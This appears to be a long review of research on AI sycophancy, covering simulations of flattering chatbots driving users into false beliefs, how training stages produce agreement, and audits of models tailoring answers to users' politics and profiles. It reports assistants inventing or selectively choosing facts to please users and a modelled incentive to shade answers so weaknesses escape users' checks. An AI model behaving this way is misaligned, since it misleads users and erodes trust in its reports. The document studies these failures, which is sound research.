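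With probability π, the bot flatters the user by reporting whatever most supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing something if neither fact supports it. Otherwise it is impartial, as she assumes. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Each report favors one view by a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so she reaches that threshold when reports for the false view outnumber those for the true one by twelve.

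With an impartial bot this almost never happened. It was significantly more common when the bot flattered in only one round in ten, and it happened in half of all conversations when the bot flattered in every round. A bot that invented things at random, regardless of what the user had said, did less damage at every rate of invention. Random errors partly cancel out, whereas a flattering error makes the user more likely to repeat the opinion that prompted it.

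Even with the bot that always flattered, half of users ended up convinced of the truth, though only by luck, and Chandra and colleagues note that users who started out more confident of the truth spiralled less often. *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a United Nations University blog post, is therefore wrong to describe the spiral as "structurally guaranteed" however sceptical the user is at first.

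They then tried two remedies. One was to bar the bot from saying anything false, so that it could flatter only by choosing between its two facts. Spirals became rarer but did not stop, and even at π = 0.1 they were significantly more common than with an impartial bot. The reason can be calculated from the simulation's settings. An impartial report supports the false view 40% of the time. If the user has just voiced the false view, a flattering bot can truthfully support it when at least one of the two facts does, which has a probability of 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. If she has voiced the true view, the bot will contradict her only when both facts do, a probability of 16%. A bot that always flatters is therefore equally likely to support either view when she is about 71% sure of the falsehood. Below that she tends to drift back towards the truth, and above it she tends to drift further away. When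 the bot can invent things, the tipping point is only 50%, which is where she starts.

The other remedy, warning the user, worked much better. She knows that the bot may be flattering her, but not how often, and she estimates π as she goes. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* reports that the scale on the chart of results for warned users runs only to 1.5%, compared with 60% for unwarned users. The rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. It declined at higher values because constant flattery is easy to spot. But a user who spots it stops trusting the bot and, with no other source, her belief stays close to 50%.

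Using both remedies together still left some excess risk when π was 0.2 or higher. The truthful bot misled warned users more often than the bot that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because selective truths leave fewer statistical traces than inventions.

So neither remedy removes the effect, but a warning makes it small. It is unclear how far this applies to real people. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* reports that the researchers regard the ideal user as an upper limit on human robustness, so real people should be expected to do worse. That doesn't follow, because the simulated user starts undecided, has no source except the bot, and changes its belief as much as each report warrants. Real people are often more stubborn, which would protect some of them from a flattering bot, though it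 also makes them resist good evidence.

Some evidence suggests that real conversations contain a loop of this kind. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports a statistical model of chat logs from users who had developed delusions. The model fitted the logs significantly better when it let the user and the chatbot influence each other. Those logs come from extreme cases, so they can't show how common the loop is.

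The simulated user always states her current belief. Someone who repeats his group's position out of loyalty, whatever he privately thinks, would give the bot the same cue in every round. Chandra and colleagues did not simulate this, but their settings imply that he would be misled if the group were wrong. With a bot that always flatters and never lies, 64% of reports would support the group's position, and no level of private doubt would change that. If he started at 50% and took the reports at face value, he would be 99% sure of the group's position after about 43 rounds on average.

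### What the assistant replaces

Chandra and colleagues compare a flattering bot with an impartial one, but many people would otherwise search for themselves, and might search badly.

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten items of evidence bear on whether permitless carry lowers crime. Five favour the claim, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and five oppose it, each with a ratio of 1/2. The gun owner starts 60% sure of the claim and the gun-control volunteer 40% sure. If they both see all ten items, the ratios cancel out and neither person's confidence changes.

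Now suppose an assistant shows each of them all five items for their own side and three of the five against it. The gun owner sees two more favourable items than unfavourable ones, so his odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 2² = 6, a probability of about 86%. The volunteer's odds fall by the same factor, to a probability of about 14%. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 71.

If they had searched alone, each might have found all five items for their own side and stopped after one item against it. The gun owner's odds would then have been 1.5 × 2⁴ = 24, or 96%, and the volunteer would have ended up at 4%, a gap of 92 points. The assistant therefore leaves them further apart than if they had seen every item, but closer together than if they had searched alone.

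### Adding identity protection

So far both of them have weighed every item fairly. In Kahan's model, a person protecting an identity assigns evidence a biased likelihood ratio, and a simple way to add this to the illustration is to let users discount unwelcome items. Let *w* be the weight a user gives them, from 1 (fair) to 0 (ignored), so that an unwelcome item divides his odds by 2ʷ instead of by 2. After *c* congenial items and *u* uncongenial ones, his odds are

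prior odds × 2^(*c* − *wu*).

For the gun owner, this gives:

| How he treats opposing items | Sees all ten | Assistant shows five for, three against | Finds five for, one against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs them fairly (*w* = 1) | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| Gives them half weight (*w* = ½) | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| Ignores them (*w* = 0) | 98% | 98% | 98% |

When the assistant omits two opposing items, a fair-minded user's confidence rises by 26 points, while the confidence of a user who gives such items half weight rises by only 5. The omission doesn't affect a user who ignores opposing items, because he wouldn't have counted them anyway. For the same reason, a balanced assistant wouldn't help him just by restoring them.

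In this version of the model, the reader's bias and the assistant's bias each add less when the other is present. Selective evidence most strongly moves people who would otherwise have listened to the other side. This suggests that researchers who test agreeable assistants only on committed partisans may find little effect and wrongly conclude that the assistants are harmless.

The result depends on the gun owner seeing all five favourable items even without the assistant. If he would have found only two of them himself and ignored everything else, he would have reached 86%, and an assistant that supplied the other three would take him to 98%. So an assistant can still harm a biased reader by finding him new arguments for his own side.

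Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, assume a relationship of that more harmful sort, in which the user's bias and the assistant's agreement multiply. They describe belief as log odds that drift back towards a resting point unless feedback keeps pushing them away. The strength of the feedback is

*a* = *a*ₑ × *a*_f,

where *a*ₑ measures how strongly the assistant echoes the user and *a*_f how much the user loves flattery. In the simplest case, where the user has no initial leaning and a number *r* sets how strongly belief is drawn back, it settles at even odds while *a* is below 2*r*. Above that threshold it ends up at one of two extremes and tends to stay there. A user who doesn't care for flattery is then safe with any assistant, and any user is safe with an assistant that doesn't echo.

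The two accounts differ over what motivation does. In the ten-item illustration, a motivated user ignores bad news, so it makes no difference whether the assistant hides it. In Ghosh and colleagues' equations, he responds strongly to good news, which the assistant can keep supplying. Both probably happen, and experiments would have to show which matters more. Ghosh and colleagues chose their parameters for illustration rather than estimating them from people's behaviour, so we can't use their threshold to work out how many users are near it.

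Biased reading could also affect what companies build. In Kahan's gun-ban experiment, people seemed to check a result more carefully when they didn't like it. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) work out how a company should respond to users who check selectively. In their model, the company's assistant is less reliable on some topic than advertised, the user doesn't know this, and the company wants the assistant to look as good as advertised. The model includes no reward for agreement itself.

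If the user checks every answer equally often, the company does best to exaggerate. A well-informed source relies less on what everyone already thought, so its answers are bolder, and the weaker assistant has to imitate them. If the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best to shade at least some answers towards her existing view, because she checks those answers less and is less likely to discover the assistant's weakness. In one numerical example, the chance of a check rises from zero for an answer that exactly matches her expectations to 25% for a very surprising one. The company then does best to shade answers towards her view in about 85% of cases.

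Cheng and Reshidi's user checks what surprises her rather than what threatens her group, and her initial belief is reasonable and the company shares it. But the gun owner who divides the numbers in a table only when the table annoys him would give a company much the same reason to agree with him. The mathematics can't show whether any company acts on this incentive.

### Where the results depend on the assumptions

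The gun owner reaches 86% only because he assumes the eight items are a fair sample. If he knew that the assistant gives everyone five items for their own side and three against, he would learn nothing from the count and should stay at 60%. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) models this kind of correction: users who expect flattery discount it, while those who underestimate it converge less.

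Many people may not make the correction. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) studied sources that choose what to share based on what their audience already believes. A substantial fraction of his participants considered only the information they were shown, and for many of them the missing information did not come to mind. These people would behave much like the unwarned user in the simulations, even though they could have considered what they hadn't been shown.

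The calculations also multiply likelihood ratios, which is correct only if the items are independent given whether the claim is true. Five favourable articles about permitless carry might all report the same study, in which case they should count as a single ratio of 2, not 2⁵ = 32. With three independent items on the other side, a gun owner who starts at 60% should fall to 27%, but will rise to 86% if they count each article separately. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found experimentally that many people double-count in this way. Even an assistant that isn't agreeable can encourage this mistake by listing every article it can find on both sides, because a reader who counts them all will lean towards whichever study got the most coverage.

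## Studies of how training produces agreement with users

The formal models start with an agreeable assistant and don't explain how it became agreeable. Researchers who tested open models after each stage of training found that much of the agreement was there before the stage that uses people's ratings. Agreement is usually attributed to companies training assistants on these ratings, because people rate an answer more highly when it agrees with the user. Ratings do favor such answers, but only modestly and to different degrees across datasets.

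### The standard account

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, gave models short biographies of users who held some view on politics, philosophy or language research. When the user then asked which of two positions was right, the models tended to pick the user's own. Large models did this when they had only learned to predict text, and training on human feedback neither added to the behaviour nor removed it, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Later papers still often cite the result to support the claim that ratings cause sycophancy.

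Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided the main evidence that training on human ratings makes assistants agree with users. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five shifted their answers towards the user's view. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted its answer. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2.

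They then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had collected for training. For each pair, a crowdworker had chosen the more helpful answer. The researchers had GPT-4 label the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the choice. Still, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

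Developers often train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict such ratings, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. The endorsements were unusually good, since the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. When they optimized answers against the preference model, some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell. The model that became Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage of training.

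### When optimizing a reward increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove exactly when training on a reward makes a model agree more. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training.) They assume that training raises the reward while keeping the model close to where it started. The ideal result of that compromise has a known form:

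πᵦ(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*

Here *x* is what the user wrote and *y* is a possible answer. π₀ is the probability that the model gives that answer before this stage of training, and πᵦ is the probability afterwards. *r* is the learned reward, and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore makes each answer more or less likely according to its reward.

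Now suppose that the user holds a false belief, and let *A* be 1 for an answer that endorses it and 0 for one that corrects it. The change in the probability of agreement is

Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*,

where the covariance is taken over the answers the original model would give. Because *A* is only ever 0 or 1, this simplifies to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*.

Training makes the model agree more often if the average of exp(β*r*) is higher over the original model's agreeing answers than over its correcting ones, and less often if it is lower. Here *r* is an answer's reward and β is how strongly training favors high-reward answers. When β is small, agreement rises if agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average. When β is large, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections earn more on average.

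In an invented example, the gun owner writes that every study of permitless carry has found that it lowers crime, which is false. The original model endorses this claim 30% of the time. Every endorsement earns a reward of 1, every correction earns 0, and β is 1. Then *m*₁ is about 2.72, *m*₀ is 1, and the chance of agreement rises from 30% to 54%. If the original model had endorsed the claim only 1% of the time, the same reward would have raised the chance of agreement to just 2.7%. So even on this account, the result depends a lot on what the model had learned earlier.

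Shapira and colleagues trace the reward for agreement back to the ratings. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap in reward between the two kinds. The direction of that gap depends on the log odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs. If the reward model fits the ratings perfectly, agreement earns more reward on average exactly when this number is positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most of the comparisons and still earn less on average. Suppose ten agreeing answers each compete with the same correction. Nine of them win 60% of the time, for log odds of 0.41 each, but the tenth is so absurd that it loses 99% of the time, for log odds of −4.6. The average is about −0.09, so correction earns slightly more reward.

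The model can learn to agree with whoever is asking, even if the data cover both sides of a dispute equally. The theorem covers views that a user's phrasing or earlier messages imply, as well as views the user states outright. In principle, a stored profile could also imply a user's views.

To find out how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several answers to each question and selected the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less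 often on the rest, which were the majority.

Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, where

λ = (1/β) log(*m*₁ / *m*₀),

or zero if that is negative. In the gun owner's case λ is 1, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and leaves the model at its original 30%. Among all the policies that stop agreement from rising, this one stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. It doesn't reduce the sycophancy that was there to begin with. Setting λ separately for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one penalty for all prompts with a false belief. They haven't trained a model this way, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

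To apply the penalty, someone must also know which beliefs are false and detect when an answer endorses them. Both are hard for contested facts, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that selective framing makes soft endorsement hard to distinguish from neutrality. The penalty would probably miss the slanted answer about permitless carry in which every sentence is true.

### What raters and automated judges reward

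A preference for agreeable answers is harmless if the users are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta therefore define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a claim the model should have corrected or qualified. Their automated grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

In their first study, they applied it to three datasets of human preferences. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues used. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users who compared two models' answers, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries.

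| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The preference for agreement was often strongest when agreement was warranted. When users made valid factual claims, the difference was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

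However, the data don't rule out raters as a partial cause. On factual claims that experts dispute, which are the most similar to the claim about permitless carry, the difference was still 9.8 points in HH-RLHF and 7.8 in Chatbot Arena, compared with 1.1 in Community Alignment. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A model trained on ratings that favor agreement with users who are right may also learn to agree with users in general. The study didn't train a model on the ratings, so it can't show whether this happens.

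Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will favour the answer that repeats it. This could explain the high figure in Chatbot Arena, but the three datasets also differ in topics, instructions to raters and the models that wrote the answers.

Many developers now use a language model instead of human raters. In their second study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether well-meant grading instructions could make such a judge reward agreement. They had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B,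 to score well on the rubric and another to score well on a rubric for the opposite value.

After 1,000 steps, the copies trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, and those trained on the opposites 36.9%, a gap of 2.95 points. The gap was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at about 6 points. A copy trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so rewarding the values added only about 2 points to what ordinary training produced. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect. When they picked 20 values at random instead, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. These results show that rubrics can cause sycophancy, but not that they cause much of it in practice. The same team's third study found a much larger increase from putting a user's profile in front of the question.

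### What each stage of training adds

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on three open models at each stage of training. The first measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in mathematics or medicine under repeated pushback. The second used the biographies from Perez and colleagues. The third, ELEPHANT, measured how often a model responded to requests for personal advice by validating the user, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a questionable premise.

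| Test | Model | Text prediction only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
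| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the average rise was about 0.3 points.

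The 92% figure understates the contribution of preference training in some cases, because a model that ignored the user would score 50% on the opinion test, not zero. Tülu 3's score rose from 72.1% to 84.8% in supervised fine-tuning and then to 92.0% in preference training, so preference training accounted for more than a third of the rise. OLMo 3's score rose most after preference training, when its developers used no ratings and rewarded it for answers that a program could check.

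Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied agreement, and they measured how strongly each training example produced it. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training scored about the same on average. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning, and the four highest-scoring datasets all came from that stage. These datasets were full of words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the measure may partly reflect a cheerful tone. In the preference data, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models, which gives some support to the standard account.

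More seriously, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the data for supervised fine-tuning. A small model that imitates them could pick up a habit that ratings had produced, which would then look like an effect of supervised fine-tuning.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training in one of the same models. When they objected to OLMo 3's correct answers, the model gave up the right answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. Yang and colleagues measured 60.5% before preference training and 63.8% after it. Yang and colleagues' test applied much more pressure, with four rounds of rebuttals that ended in a citation, and may have left less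 room for an increase. In Tülu 3, both teams found that preference training made the model give way less often.

Yet the increase in OLMo 3 doesn't seem to come from anyone preferring agreement. For nearly half of the pairs, the developers had collected no ratings and treated a large model's answer as better than a tiny model's. The large model gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs with the labels reversed, the resulting model gave way only 0.6% of the time. Across the whole preference dataset, 5.9% of the preferred answers agreed with a user's stance, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer in just 10.6% of cases. The trained model apparently picked up the large model's tendency to give way from slight differences spread across the dataset.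 Preference training can thus produce sycophancy even when the preferences favour answers that correct the user.

Some of the disagreement about which training stage is responsible comes from treating two behaviours as one: following a suggestion in the question and giving way to a later objection. Yao and colleagues compared the two in 13 versions of open models. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned towards a suggested answer, more so when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every model with further training gave way more often, including those whose only further training was supervised fine-tuning. If the user named an alternative answer, these models switched to it in 61–100% of cases, and several did so almost as often when they had been confident in their first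 answer.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five model families in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. In four of them, the text-prediction version switched to a suggested or hinted answer less than 4% as often as the finished version. Yao and colleagues instead found that finished models switched less often, because they held their answers more firmly. The two teams used several of the same models, so the wording and format of the questions probably affect the results a great deal.

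The gun owner's case is more like a user suggesting an answer than a user objecting to one, because the assistant learns about his views before it answers. If Yao and colleagues are right, the tendency to favour answers that fit such information begins when a model learns to predict text. This makes sense, since what a person writes usually helps predict the text that follows.

### Training for warmth

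Agreement can also increase when developers train for something else that users like. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to make them warmer without changing their content. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, including GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten replies. The training used no ratings and did not reward agreement.

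The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, with an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. All but the smallest warm model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the models hadn't simply become less capable.

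Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. So the warmth, or something that came with it, caused most of the increase in errors in the warm models. Telling a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. People who write warmly often avoid contradicting their readers, and the models may have learned the two habits together.

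### From open models to products

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than current commercial assistants. Size alone may not matter much for some results. Yao and colleagues found that larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, responded similarly to suggestions. Training for warmth increased errors in GPT-4o as well as in small models. In Blank and colleagues' tests, larger models often gave in to objections more readily than smaller ones. But a more capable model may have more confidence in the facts, and the theorem implies that training on ratings then has less to amplify.

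The source of the reward is a bigger difference. The developers of the open models used fixed sets of comparisons, many of which came from other models, whereas a company with a popular product can use its customers' reactions. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an early case at Chai Research, which ran a chatbot platform. The researchers built a reward model from 50 million partial conversations, using signs such as star ratings and the number of further messages the user sent. The chatbot then wrote several replies and sent the one with the highest score. The researchers measured how many users came back in live experiments. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the heart emojis that users attach to replies, partly because they correlate with long-term satisfaction.

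Users can send a heart or keep chatting whether or not the answer was correct. The person reacting is also the person who asked, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias in that situation. The gun owner would be rating answers to his own questions about gun laws, and he might well give a thumbs-up to one that suited his club. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and it has blamed the flattery on giving short-term feedback too much weight. But companies also reward correctness, and they can filter the clicks or give other signals more weight. No study covered here compares otherwise identical versions of a commercial assistant with and without live ratings, so the size of the ratings' effect is unknown.

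Tuning for approval is therefore only a partial explanation. It fits the modest lean towards agreement in human ratings, and it would explain why agreement increases where the reward favours it. It doesn't explain why models defer to suggestions before any training on ratings, or why OLMo 3 became more sycophantic on data that didn't favour agreement. It may explain more in products that learn from their own users' clicks. A company that wanted a less agreeable assistant would have to change more than its ratings, starting with the example answers it trains the model to imitate.

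## Tests of whether assistants change answers to suit the user's identity

Assistants often change their answers when they know who is asking. Their answers on policy shift a great deal, but their factual claims shift much less, at least where the evidence is overwhelming. Many models are also more likely to leave a false claim uncorrected when they have a profile of the user, though the size of this effect varies enormously between models.

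Researchers test this by asking a model the same question several times and changing only the information it has about the user. Suppose the gun owner and the gun-control volunteer both ask whether their state should adopt permitless carry, and then whether it would raise violent crime. If the assistant recommends the law to him and advises her against it, it has changed its stance on a policy. If it tells him that crime would fall and her that it would rise, it has changed its factual claims, which is far worse. It could also give them the same facts in a different order, or just take a warmer tone with one of them. Most tests measure stance on policy, which is probably the easiest of these to shift and is the least informative about how assistants treat contested facts.

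### Telling the model the user's politics

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 500 multiple-choice Pew Research Center survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. For each question, the researchers checked whether the model's answers were closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents. In some runs they added a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

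| What the prompt said about the user | Questions answered more like Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the above |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

One sentence moved all six models from the Democratic side to the Republican side. On the main measure, which compares whole distributions of answers, the models shifted about eight times as far for a conservative user as for a progressive one. Some of this difference arises because the models started on the left and had little room to move further left. The models that started furthest left also shifted the most to the right, although a correlation across six models is weak evidence.

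The researchers also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. When the prompt gave no identity, the models picked the option Democrats prefer in 75% of cases, compared with 19% when the user was described as a conservative Republican. An assistant that knows nothing about the user may therefore still tailor its answers to an assumed user, probably a left-leaning academic. This complicates the comparison between personalized and impartial assistants, because switching off the gun owner's profile might only slant the answers towards somebody else.

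These were questions of opinion, and the prompt asked for the model's view. The added sentence is also slightly ambiguous, and a model that misread it as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican would produce the same result.

A party label identifies a user's politics but not their opinion on a particular issue. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of identity and opinion separately in 13 models. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas and attached each to an invented news event with evidence for both sides. In one event, stricter air-quality standards raise investment in renewable energy by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. Each model had to give an opinion on the news. In some runs the prompt also described one of nine political types, such as "Committed Conservatives". In others it included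 a first-person argument for one side, with nothing about the person making it. A panel of three models, two of which were also being tested, scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

Every model shifted towards the position it associated with the user's political type, even though the user had expressed no opinion. To compare models, Fu and colleagues measured the gap between how far right and how far left each kind of information could pull an answer:

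| Model | Gap from identity | Gap from stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative figure means that Kimi K2.5 moved away from opinions that users expressed. Across all 13 models, the more a model's answers shifted with the user's identity, the less they tended to shift with the user's opinions (rank correlation −0.76). Thirteen models are too few to establish the exact ordering. Still, Kimi K2.5 would have appeared unusually independent in a test that varied only the user's opinions, even though it was among the models most sensitive to the user's identity.

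When a prompt contained both an identity and an opinion, answers shifted by much less than the sum of the two separate shifts. The answers usually followed the opinion, but when a Committed Conservative argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost 7 points to the right. This is the most worrying result for identity-protective belief. The gun owner might have come to support his town's purchase permits because of his daughter, and the assistant would still give him the club's position.

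Fu and colleagues argue that shifts driven by identity are harder to detect than shifts driven by opinion. Their judges found that 9% of answers left out one side's facts or arguments when the model had no information about the user, compared with 20% when it had the user's identity and 28% when it had the user's opinion. The shares of answers that treated one position as the only defensible one were 18%, 30% and 38%. Identity therefore produced fewer visible signs of bias than opinion, but it still roughly doubled the rate of omissions. The prompt also told the models not to mention the user's social category, which removed the most obvious clue that an answer was tailored.

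Other features of the design probably enlarged the shifts. The descriptions covered each group's politics as well as its demographics, so the models had less to infer than they would from a remark about a shooting club. The prompt also presented the task as an analysis for a user with that background. The judges' scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.63 on the 100 responses that both rated), so they are an imperfect guide to how people would read the answers.

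### Profiles and past conversations

Few users introduce themselves with a political label, so an assistant usually has to rely on what they have said before. Jain and colleagues collected such conversations from 38 American college students, who spent two weeks asking a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an assistant. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice, giving them a student's whole conversation, a profile summarising it, or neither.

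The requests for advice came from ten Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong and readers decided that they were. An answer counted as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with conversation (points) | Change with profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
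| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles had a large effect on three models, but the effect may have had little to do with who the students were. Each profile came with a prompt telling the model to personalize its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. Conversations that had nothing to do with any student also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sycophancy did not differ significantly with the student's gender or politics, or with how well a model understood the student's personality. Some models seem to become more agreeable whenever a conversation gets long or a prompt asks them to be personal.

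The researchers found a different pattern when they asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini about politics. The models explained one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, including immigration, abortion and taxes. Each student compared answers written with and without access to their conversation and rated on a four-point scale how closely each one matched their own views. On average, the conversation made no significant difference. But the models had also guessed each student's politics, and the match was closer when the student considered the guess accurate. Ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher for guesses the student considered very accurate than when the model declined to guess.

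This fits the idea that a model must work out a user's politics before it can mirror them, but the evidence is not strong. The same students rated both the guesses and the answers, and the statistical model did not separately adjust for students who rate everything generously, so they could account for some of the association. It also isn't clear that the mirroring was a fault. No single immigration policy is the correct choice, so a conservative proposal is a reasonable answer to a conservative student who asks for one. Mirroring would do more harm if every later answer came from the same side.

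In their third study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a profile makes a model agree when it should not. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with a particular invented person. The claims ranged from facts and moral judgements to the user's opinion of their own work. Fourteen models answered every message under several conditions, and a grader counted cases of inappropriate agreement, in which a model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

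| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about science and mathematics | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with a user, but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about science and mathematics, but no profile | −1.45 |

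The last two conditions are controls. Profiles raised agreement only when they fit the user, so the effect didn't come from the profile format alone. The science and mathematics control slightly lowered agreement, so the length of a conversation doesn't explain the increase either. The effect of conversations was less specific to the user than that of profiles, because a chat with a different invented person also raised agreement.

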